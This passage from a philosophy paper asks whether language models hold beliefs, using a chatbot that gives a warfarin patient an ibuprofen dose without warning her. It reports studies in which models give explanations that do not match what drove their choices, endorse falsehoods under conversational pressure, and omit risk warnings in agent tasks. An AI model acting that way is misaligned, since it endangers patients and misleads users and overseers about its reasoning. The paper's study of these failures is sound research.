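Smolin and Wilder estimated α_j and β_j from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions by how often they put two cases in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and they also worked for kinds of decision and domains that the researchers had left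 out when fitting the formula. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

Weaker models were much less predictable. They also tended to need a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, the probability they stated when asked had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

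An interpretationist should take this as good evidence that capable models have beliefs about matters such as whether a patient has kidney disease. But all 16 prompts raised the matter directly and told the model to reason before answering. None had the patient ask about something else, such as whether a high-protein diet would help him lose weight. A model could answer all 16 coherently and still recommend the diet without mentioning his kidneys. The results are therefore compatible with those of Tang and colleagues, whose models did badly when nobody asked about the risk.

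The method could be extended to volunteered warnings. Researchers could question a model directly about many patients, infer how strongly it believes ibuprofen would endanger each one, and then have each patient ask only about the dose. If the model warned only the patients it considered most at risk, its silence in the warfarin case might reflect a weak belief that ibuprofen would endanger that patient. If it rarely warned even the patients it considered most at risk, the strength of its belief would not explain the silence.

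### What a model says drove its choice

Results from Freedman and Toni suggest that the model's own explanation of why it left the warning out would be unreliable. Some of their prompts asked models to choose between two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and patient adherence. A formula like Smolin and Wilder's, with a separate weight for each attribute, predicted 80.4% of new choices across all subjects. The attribute that a model named as most important matched the formula's only 61.0% of the time.

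Some of these mismatches occurred where two attributes had almost equal influence. The model and the formula disagreed in 42.0% of these near-ties, compared with 11.0% of cases where one attribute clearly stood out. To find out which was right when they disagreed, Freedman and Toni removed the ratings for one attribute from the prompt and asked again. Across 314 disagreements, removing the attribute the formula picked changed the choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the one the model named changed it 36.0% of the time. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so they were not naming attributes at random.

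If the patient asked why the model left out the bleeding, the model might answer that she had asked only about the dose. That might be true, or it might be a plausible reason produced after the fact. Answers to direct questions, like this one, are a poor guide to what the model does when nobody asks.

### Answers that give way under pressure

Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* require a model's dispositions to be fairly stable unless new evidence appears. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models would keep to five well-established claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat, during a long argument. Over up to 20 turns, the researchers appealed to friendship and trust, exploited earlier concessions, and argued that a model cannot really know anything. They offered no evidence against the claims. They tested eight models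 available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026.

Every model eventually endorsed a falsehood or explicitly suspended judgment. The newer models were more resistant. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, for example, withstood the early challenges and gave way only when the researchers questioned the models' standing to know anything and the way they were arguing.

This is weaker evidence of instability than it may seem. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it did so in at least one of five runs, so their results do not show how often it happens. They counted suspending judgment about the Earth's shape the same as saying that it is flat. They excluded answers that a model openly framed as hypothetical, but they acknowledge that a model could have been playing along without saying so. They also did not test people, who may concede in a philosophy seminar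 that they cannot know they have hands, yet still act as if they do. The abstract of an earlier version of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* concluded that current models fall short of human-level cognition, but the later version concludes only that models did not maintain these particular claims against every challenge.

If a model gives way and agrees that the Earth is flat, researchers could check whether its other answers change too. For example, they could ask what time it is in Tokyo when it is noon in London, and why the times differ. If the model explains time zones in the usual way, it has probably changed only what it is willing to say. In one conversation, GPT-4o went on to describe the sun and horizon of a flat Earth in some detail, but a novelist could do the same without believing any of it.

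### Five readings of the variation

In the warfarin case, the model explains the danger under one prompt and leaves it out under another. There are at least five ways to interpret this, and different observations would favour each.

| Reading | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model has no belief about the danger | Trivial changes, such as writing "Advil" for ibuprofen, reverse its answer even when the patient asks directly |
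| The model is an in-between case | It reliably explains the danger when asked and reliably omits it otherwise, whatever instructions or reminders it has |
| Something masks the belief | A general reminder to be careful brings the warning back, and the model had represented the danger before the reminder |
| The prompt changes the belief | The model's estimates of the risk, its decisions and its warnings all shift together |
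| There are different believers | The model's answers are consistent within each conversation or persona but conflict between them |

Wilder says that an agent has no beliefs if it is so disordered that you can't predict its response to one situation from its response to another. The nine models that Tang and colleagues tested had a regular pattern, though an undesirable one: all of them did best on the knowledge test and worst on the execution test. The weakest models in Smolin and Wilder's study came closer to disorder, but their decisions still tended to rise and fall with the inferred belief.

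Calling the model an in-between case describes the split in its behaviour without explaining it, so this reading can be true whatever caused the split. Tang and colleagues suggest one possible cause, which is that developers do most safety training on conversations, and the caution models learn there may not carry over to tasks with tools. That would not explain the warfarin case, which is itself a conversation, but a model could similarly have learned to discuss drug interactions mainly when asked about them.

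### Whether a reminder uncovers a belief or creates one

A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, and philosophers say the foam masks its fragility. An instruction or a filter that stops a model from giving warnings could mask a belief in the same way.

In Tang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 acted safely in 15.6% of scenarios without safety instructions and in 69.2% with them. Automatic helpfulness scores also rose for all eight models tested with the instructions. If the agents had already been aware of the risks but ignored them to finish their tasks, the instructions should have made them less helpful. The higher scores therefore count against the idea that the agents were simply trading safety for results, although a grader might also have rated a cautious action as more helpful.

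The improvement has two other explanations. The instructions contained detailed guidelines, which may have told the agents which dangers to look for. And even a vague reminder may lead a model to draw a new conclusion, one it previously had only a disposition to believe. Researchers could separate these possibilities in the warfarin case by adding a short reminder that names no drug or danger, such as "please be careful", after the patient's message. Like a follow-up question, the reminder could not change what the model had already computed. It uncovered a belief if the conclusion that she may bleed was present beforehand and the warning depended on it, but helped to create the belief if the conclusion appeared only afterwards.

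Tang and colleagues got better results by using the same model as both the agent and a critic that judged each proposed action before the agent took it. A further step rewrote the record as a short summary for the critic. With this arrangement, GPT-4o mini acted safely in 71.6% of scenarios, compared with 26.8% with the safety instructions alone. The critic answers a direct question about risk, which these models were good at. This suggests a practical way to help the patient, but it doesn't show that the agent believed there was a risk when it proposed the action.

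### Changed beliefs and changed caution

A prompt can also give a model a good reason to change its beliefs. If the chatbot's operator states that a pharmacist has checked every user's medicines for interactions, the model may reasonably come to believe that this patient is at lower risk. It may then leave out the warning because of that change in belief.

Researchers could use Smolin and Wilder's formula to distinguish a change in belief from a loss of caution. Suppose that, with no special instructions, the model puts the chance that ibuprofen will harm the patient at 8% and warns her about any risk above 2%. If the operator's statement lowers its estimate to 1%, its belief has changed. If an instruction to be brief leaves the estimate at 8% but raises the threshold for a warning to 10%, its belief is the same but it has become less cautious. In both cases the patient gets no warning. Researchers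 would need to ask for the estimate in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking about the risk could prompt the warning.

The patient might also argue with the model. If she says she has taken the two drugs together for years without trouble, that is weak evidence, and the model could reasonably lower its estimate of the risk slightly. But if the model drops its warning only because she says she would be hurt if it disagreed, it might have lost an unstable belief or might be humouring her. Asking for its estimate in another copy of the conversation, with the emotional appeal left in, would not distinguish between these explanations. Its advice on a related matter, such as whether she should look out for unusual bruising, would be more revealing.

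A model's own earlier answers can also influence it. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, distinguish traits that stay constant during a conversation from traits that mirror how the model has behaved in it so far. They found that truthfulness could be either, depending on the context. If the model had already answered several questions about doses without adding warnings, it might leave this one out to match. Those earlier answers are not evidence that the drugs are safe together, so a model that became less worried because of them would have changed its belief for a bad reason. Ward and colleagues studied older models and measured beliefs only through direct questions, which they say give a narrow view of what a model believes.

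### Which entity would be the believer

If one person says a drug is safe and another says it is dangerous, neither has contradicted herself. Likewise, a model's conflicting answers might not be a self-contradiction if they came from different believers. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss what those believers could be, building on a list of candidates from Chalmers.

The most obvious candidate for what holds the beliefs is the model, defined by its architecture and weights. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects this candidate for three reasons. The model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs. The second reason matters most in the warfarin case, because the weights can hold the fact about the two drugs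 but nothing about this patient. The belief about the drugs and the belief about the patient might therefore belong to different things.

A piece of hardware is a worse candidate. Machines in different cities may process successive messages in one conversation, and one machine may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers and others therefore consider the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. This is close to what "instance" means here.

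Some chatbots switch models partway through a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers prefers to identify the believer with a thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. Suppose a fast model gave the patient the dose, and a reasoning model then took over and warned her. If the believer is the thread, the same believer gave her the dose and realised the danger late, whereas if each virtual instance is a separate believer, the one that warned her had never given her the dose.

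Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over the thread because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They are replying to Jonathan Birch, who argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for any lasting mind. They calculate that in Llama 3 70B, the computation at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate streams of information from earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. A different model taking over the conversation receives only the text.

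Birch could answer that those numbers add no information, because a computer can recalculate them from the transcript and the weights. That is true, but whether a state counts as a memory usually depends on what caused it. If the model concluded while reading the patient's message that she might bleed, and that conclusion helped cause a later warning, then it connects the message to the warning much as a person's memory connects what she learned to what she says. The reply to Birch is therefore good wherever researchers can show that the model reached such a conclusion and that it had that effect.

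The remaining candidates are personas, the characters that a model takes on, such as a helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, as if it had adopted an "evil" character. Other researchers have found persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to particular character traits. Beckmann and Butlin take these findings to support two further views of what the believer is: a persona within a single conversation, or a persona wherever the same model adopts it.

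An operator could tell the chatbot to act as a careful pharmacist or as a brisk receptionist, and only the pharmacist might warn the patient. Researchers could test whether the two personas have different beliefs by keeping the prompt the same and steering the model along a persona vector. If its risk estimates changed along with its warnings across many drugs, that would support the view that the personas are different believers. If the receptionist gave the same estimate as the pharmacist when asked, the two would share the belief and differ only in what they mentioned.

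Smolin and Wilder tested how far instances of one model share their beliefs. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason in writing about the same case five separate times. After each piece of reasoning, they asked for a probability five times. They then calculated how much of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning:

ICC = (variance between pieces of reasoning) / (variance between them + variance within them)

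This fraction, the intraclass correlation, would be 0 if the reasoning made no difference to the answer and 1 if it completely determined it. It was typically around 0.5. Smolin and Wilder also predicted a model's answers after one piece of reasoning, first from its other answers after the same reasoning and then from its answers after different reasoning. The predictions were generally better with the same reasoning, but still better than chance with different reasoning. Instances of one model therefore seem to share much of what they believe about a case, presumably because they share weights, but each also reaches conclusions of its own.

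The instances' disagreement does not prove that they are separate believers, since one doctor who considered the same patient on five different days might also arrive at five different estimates. But the doctor could remember Monday's estimate on Tuesday and ask herself why it had changed, whereas the instances had no access to each other's reasoning. That lack of access gives us some reason to treat them as separate believers, whether or not they disagree.

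Without an independent reason like this, one could explain away any inconsistency by inventing another believer. Beckmann and Butlin say that interpretationists such as Goldstein and Lederman want to avoid dividing a system too finely. Wilder also raises the possibility that a single agent underlies a model's personas, in which case conflicts between the personas might show that this agent's beliefs are incoherent.

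The different-believers reading could explain why the patient gets only the warfarin dose in one conversation but a warning in a separate one where she asks about safety from the start. If she gets the dose and then asks in the same conversation whether she is at risk, both answers come from the same virtual instance, unless the system has switched models, and probably from the same persona. One of the other readings has to explain why it warned her only the second time.

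## Which kind of belief blame for an omission requires

A father has known for years that his son is allergic to peanuts, but one rushed morning he packs the boy a peanut butter sandwich without thinking of the allergy. A doctor reads in a patient's notes that he takes warfarin, then prescribes ibuprofen for his headache. She learned long ago that the two drugs are dangerous together and would have seen the problem if she had paused, but she never connects that fact with this patient. It is natural to blame both the father and the doctor, though neither was thinking of any danger.

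An act can be wrong without the person being to blame for it. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, Rosen (1999) gives the example of a kleptomaniac who takes a candy bar. She acts wrongly, but that doesn't settle whether she is blameworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually think blame requires enough control over what one did and enough awareness of it. Suppose John presses what he takes to be a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. It seems John is to blame only if he was aware of what he was doing, what might result, what made it wrong, and perhaps some alternative. In the warfarin case, the model would have to be aware that it was giving a dose of ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, that she might bleed, that this made it wrong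 to say nothing, and that it could have warned her.

### Tracing blame back to a knowing wrong

Zimmerman (1997), in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance*, describes Perry, who accidentally harms Doris while trying to save her from a wrecked car. Zimmerman went on to argue that ignorance excuses far more often than we suppose. Gideon Rosen published a similar argument in 2004, which FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, reconstructs step by step. What the two versions share comes to this:

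1. A person is directly to blame for a wrong only if she was aware, when she did it, that it was wrong.
2. If she acted from ignorance, she is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
3. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so she is to blame for her ignorance only if it resulted from something she is to blame for having done, or failed to do, earlier.
4. Premise 1 applies to that earlier conduct too. If she was also unaware that *it* was wrong, her blame has to come from something earlier still.
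5. Nobody has an endless history of blameworthy acts.
6. Therefore, anyone who is to blame for a wrong either knew it was wrong or did it as a result of an earlier wrong that she knew to be wrong.

In *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense*, Clarke describes a clinician who gives a patient blood of the wrong type, although the chart and the label on the blood plainly show the mismatch. Standard practice requires a final check of both. If she knew she ought to check and decided not to, her ignorance of the mismatch came from a knowing wrong. If the check never crossed her mind, we have to look for an earlier knowing wrong. Even a knowing decision to skip the check may not be enough, because the argument, as Clarke presents it, also requires that she was aware at the time that skipping it risked leaving her ignorant later.

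Few mistakes have a history like that, so Zimmerman concludes that people are to blame much less often than we think. Rosen concludes that we can never be confident that someone acted against her own clear judgment, because she may have talked herself out of that judgment or failed to call it to mind. FitzPatrick replies that he knows he shouldn't eat a third helping of ice cream even while he is eating it. People also often feel guilt or shame as they act, which is good evidence that they know better. This is a fair answer to Rosen, but it doesn't help with our two cases, since neither the father nor the doctor felt any guilt at the time.

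### Why Zimmerman requires occurrent belief

Zimmerman thinks the father doesn't meet premise 1, although he believed that his son was allergic, because the awareness the premise requires is occurrent belief. In this debate, "occurrent" means conscious, rather than just active or available.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zimmerman argues that a person cannot intend to heed or ignore a belief that is not occurrent. She therefore does not deliberately act on it or despite it, and it plays no part in her reasons for acting. But she is to blame only if her belief that she is doing wrong plays a part in those reasons. The father's knowledge of the allergy played no part in his reasons for making the sandwich, so on this view he is blameless unless his lapse results from an earlier wrong he knowingly committed.

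Zimmerman means a belief that the act is wrong overall, which is more than a belief that it is dangerous. A doctor who consciously thought "this could make him bleed" but judged that pain relief was worth the risk would not have this belief. Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert, think it is enough to be aware of the features that make an act wrong, such as the harm it will do, whether or not one believes the act is wrong.

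### Beliefs that were not in mind

In *Tracing Culpable Ignorance*, Peels (2011) imagines babysitting for a friend, who tells him that her four-year-old daughter is seriously allergic to milk. An hour later he forgets and gives the girl a glass of milk. Peels thinks he would clearly be to blame, although he neither acted against his conscious judgment nor was ignorant. He takes ignorance to be the lack of a true belief, and he still had the true belief about the allergy but did not activate it. Douglas Husak also appeals to forgetting to argue that dispositional belief is enough for blame.

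Peels answers Zimmerman with the example of telling a class that Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. He says it partly because he believes that there are students in the room and that they ought to know the date, but without consciously considering either belief. Beliefs can therefore be among our reasons without being occurrent. Zimmerman allows this for routine actions, but Peels may never have said that sentence before. If saying it still counts as routine, so does much of what we do, and Zimmerman's exception covers a large share of the cases he meant to exclude.

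The lecture shows that a belief can guide an action without being in mind. But the babysitter's belief about milk had no effect, and that was the problem. Peels's argument better fits someone who acts despite a belief he isn't thinking about. For example, John might plan to injure Mary while thinking only about how to avoid getting caught, although he believes that hurting her is wrong. Ishtiyaque Haji's cases of self-deception are similar. Susan wants to fit in with friends who say that nobody has to pay taxes, so she consciously judges that they are right but unconsciously still believes she ought to pay. Beliefs like these plausibly play some part in what people do. But for the babysitter and the father, Peels has to rely on his further claim that they could and should have remembered.

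Neil Levy offers a test of whether a person could have remembered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Levy sided with Zimmerman and Rosen in 2011 but had dropped the requirement of occurrent belief by 2014. He now counts a person as aware of information if she can retrieve it effortlessly and easily for use in her reasoning. This excludes beliefs she could recover only with long effort. The test is harder to apply to the father. He would have remembered the allergy at once if anyone had asked whether his son could eat peanuts, but he didn't think of it even with the jar in his hand. Whether retrieval was easy depends on whether we consider the prompts he could have had or only those he did have.

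The doctor is a harder case for this approach, because she had only a disposition to believe that her patient was in danger. Peels could say that we can blame her for not activating what she knew about the drugs. But she would then have failed to make an inference as well as to remember, and his babysitting example doesn't show that people are to blame for failing to draw a conclusion.

Peels also thinks that people knowingly do wrong more often than Zimmerman supposes, especially in gathering evidence. Students know they should prepare for an exam and don't, and police officers knowingly leave evidence uncollected. Such duties are easy to neglect because people can't foresee exactly what they will fail to learn or what harm will follow. If the doctor had skipped a drug-interaction check she knew she ought to run, she could be to blame even on Zimmerman's view, as long as she realised that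 skipping it carried some risk.

Peels also gives a calculation, which is less persuasive. Suppose that 95% of blameworthy acts go back to an earlier blameworthy act. The chance that a chain continues for n steps is then 0.95ⁿ, which falls below a half by the fourteenth step, so nearly every chain eventually reaches a knowing wrong. This blocks the inference to an endless chain. But the calculation starts from blameworthy acts, and Zimmerman can agree that all of those go back to a knowing wrong. It doesn't show how many acts done from ignorance go back to one.

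### People who should have noticed

In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher argues that a person can be to blame for something she was completely unaware of. On a hot day, Alessandra leaves the family dog in the car while she collects her children from school, which normally takes a few minutes. A dispute about their behaviour takes hours to sort out, and she forgets the dog, which she later finds unconscious. She wasn't indifferent to the dog, and leaving it for a few minutes wasn't wrong, so there is no earlier fault to blame her for. Sher still thinks she is to blame. He holds that a person meets the epistemic condition if she was aware of the relevant facts, or if she should and could have been aware of them and her failure came from features that make her the person she is. In Alessandra's case, those features include her concern for her children and her anxiety about conflict.

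A review on Jotwell explains that Sher adds a capacity requirement to this standard to answer the worry that a fully objective one would expect blind people to see. But a person's own trait doesn't excuse her just because it made the mistake more likely.

Clarke defends a similar view with a case like the doctor's. Bob lets his eight-year-old son take the dog out alone. The dog has lunged at other dogs several times, but Bob doesn't think of this when his son asks. The dog gets loose and bites a neighbour. Bob has the information he needs and the ordinary abilities to remember, notice what matters and ask himself questions. Clarke argues that if nothing prevents him from using those abilities, it is reasonable to expect him to realise that he shouldn't say yes.

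Critics doubt that we can say what someone "could" have noticed. For Sher, it means what she would have noticed in an appropriate range of similar situations. If the range includes only emergencies like the one at the school, Alessandra might hardly ever remember the dog, but if remembering in one imaginable situation is enough, almost anyone could have noticed almost anything. Levy adds that remembering at the right moment isn't under our control, so it is partly luck, and that a mere lapse shows nothing about how much a person cares. He and Talbert suspect that we blame forgetful people because we see a bad outcome and wrongly infer that they didn't care. However, experiments by Samuel Murray and colleagues in 2019 suggested that people's judgments of blame depend mainly on whether the person had a good opportunity to remember, though this doesn't show whether those judgments are right.

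Sher's account explains our two cases better than the dispositional one. If the father had suffered a concussion that morning that left his belief about the allergy in memory but temporarily out of reach, we would excuse him, although he had the same stored belief. In the original case, we blame him because he had every opportunity to use it. Similarly, if the doctor catches this interaction in nearly every patient she sees, we can reasonably expect her to have caught it here, even though she had not yet formed the belief that this patient was in danger. A defender of Zimmerman can still reject these judgments as unreliable and keep premise 1.

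### Knowing without believing

In the 1960s, Colin Radford used the case of Jean to challenge the usual view that knowledge is a kind of belief. Jean insists that he knows no English history but gets several dates right in a quiz. He thinks he is guessing, though he once learned the dates. Radford held that Jean knows the dates without believing his answers.

Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel later put similar stories to members of the public. In one, a student named Kate has studied the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, but her mind goes blank under time pressure. She writes down the right year, thinking it only a guess. Most people said Kate knew the date, but far fewer said she believed it. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied that people may have taken "believe" to mean occurrent belief. When Rose and Schaffer made clear that they were asking about what Kate had stored in memory,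 most people said she did believe it. Another reply separates a thin sense of "belief", which requires little more than storing the information as true, from a thick sense that also involves endorsing it. On this view, Kate would have a thin belief about the date but not a thick one.

The cases of Jean and Kate give little support to the claim that a model knows about a hazard when a probe finds it encoded but the model never mentions it. Like Kate, the model has information that it doesn't confidently assert. But Kate's information produced the right answer on her exam paper, whereas in the triage study by Basu and colleagues there was no good evidence that the hazard encoding had any such effect in the cases the model missed. It was more as if Kate had left the line blank and a brain scan had then picked out the right year. A closer parallel to Kate would be a model that said it could only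 guess which of two drug combinations was dangerous, but guessed right every time because of what it had learned in training.

The model in the warfarin case would confidently explain the general fact about the two drugs when asked, which Kate could not do. But if it had never applied that fact to the patient, it did not yet have the corresponding knowledge about her.

Knowledge without belief also seems unlikely to matter to blame. Rosen imagines Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a notorious liar. Dorfman has no good reason to trust that the powder is arsenic, so he doesn't know that it is, but he believes it, and he is as much to blame as if he had known. This suggests that belief matters more than knowledge. If a doctor's grasp of the interaction were as shaky as Kate's grasp of the date, so that she had only a vague sense that something might be wrong, we would blame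 her mainly for not looking it up. Guerrero defends a principle of this kind, "Don't Know, Don't Kill", on which a person should hold back when she is unsure whether what she is about to do is seriously wrong.

### What each view implies about the warfarin case

The verdicts in the table hold only if blaming a model can be appropriate at all. It might not be, because the model may lack the right kind of control over what it does, or because blame may make sense only for beings with experiences or lasting relationships. Each row covers a case in which the model, when it gave the dose, had one kind of state with the content that ibuprofen could make this patient bleed. The columns show whether that state would meet the epistemic condition for blaming the model directly.

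| State | Zimmerman: conscious belief that the act is wrong | Peels and Levy: a belief that could easily have come to mind | Sher: aware, or should and could have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active encoding | No, unless it was part of a conscious belief that silence was wrong | Only if the encoding was a belief | Yes, if the model could have used it to notice the risk |
| Judgment | Only if it was conscious and the model also judged that silence was wrong | Yes | Yes |
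| Stored belief | No | Yes, if it was easy to retrieve while giving the dose | Yes, if the model could have retrieved it |
| Tacit belief | No | Yes, if the model could easily have made it explicit | Yes, if the model could have made it explicit |
| Disposition to believe | No, since it had no belief yet | No, unless a stored belief about the drugs is enough | Yes, if the model should and could have drawn the conclusion |

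Zimmerman's condition requires consciousness, so it is almost impossible to establish for a model. The nearest evidence would be a sentence in the reasoning text such as "I ought to warn her, but I won't." On his view, an agent can also be to blame because of an earlier wrong it knowingly committed, but an instance of a model has little opportunity to commit one. If the conversation began with the patient's message, the instance could not have skipped its studies or ignored a colleague's advice before then. At most, it could have decided earlier in its reasoning not to check for interactions.

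Whether the model met Peels and Levy's condition depends largely on whether it had already connected the drugs with this patient. It was like the father if it had, and like the doctor if it hadn't. The tests that separate stored belief from a disposition to believe would therefore also help settle whether it met the condition.

On Sher's view, those tests matter less than what the model could have noticed, which researchers can study more easily than anyone judging Alessandra could. They can send the patient's message to the model hundreds of times, with small changes of wording, and count the warnings. If the model warned her in 95 out of 100 runs, an answer without the warning would look like a lapse by a system that could have noticed. If it warned her in only 2, it would be hard to say it could have noticed under that kind of prompt, however well it answered direct questions. Someone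 would still have to decide which variations are similar enough to count. Levy's objection about luck also applies, because some of the difference between runs comes from the random choice of words.

### What the developer could have found out

When we ask whether the company that built the chatbot is to blame, the relevant awareness is that of its staff. Nobody doubts that they have beliefs and can deserve blame. They could also have learned more beforehand, so tracing blame back to an earlier failure to learn is much more promising for them than for the model.

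Suppose an engineer believed the company ought to test the chatbot on questions from patients who take warfarin, realised that skipping the test might leave a dangerous fault undetected, and skipped it to meet a deadline. She would be to blame even on Zimmerman's view, although she did not know that this particular patient existed. If nobody thought of running the test, Zimmerman would excuse them unless they had knowingly done wrong earlier. Sher would ask whether people in their position should and could have thought of it. For a product that gives out doses of common medicines, they plainly should have.

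It is also easier to say what the developer ought to have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes duties to inquire from norms that require a person to be aware of something. People can decide to run a test, but they cannot simply decide to become aware of a danger.

Compensation for the patient may not require anyone to have been aware of the danger. Trofimov notes that legal theorists who oppose criminal punishment for negligence, on the ground that a negligent person is unaware of the risk, still accept liability for negligence in tort, the law of compensation for harm. In a tort claim, the missing warning would matter as a fault that the developer could have found by asking the model for doses as patients do and counting how often it left the warning out. The developer could have done this without first deciding whether the model had a stored belief about the danger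 or only a disposition to form one.
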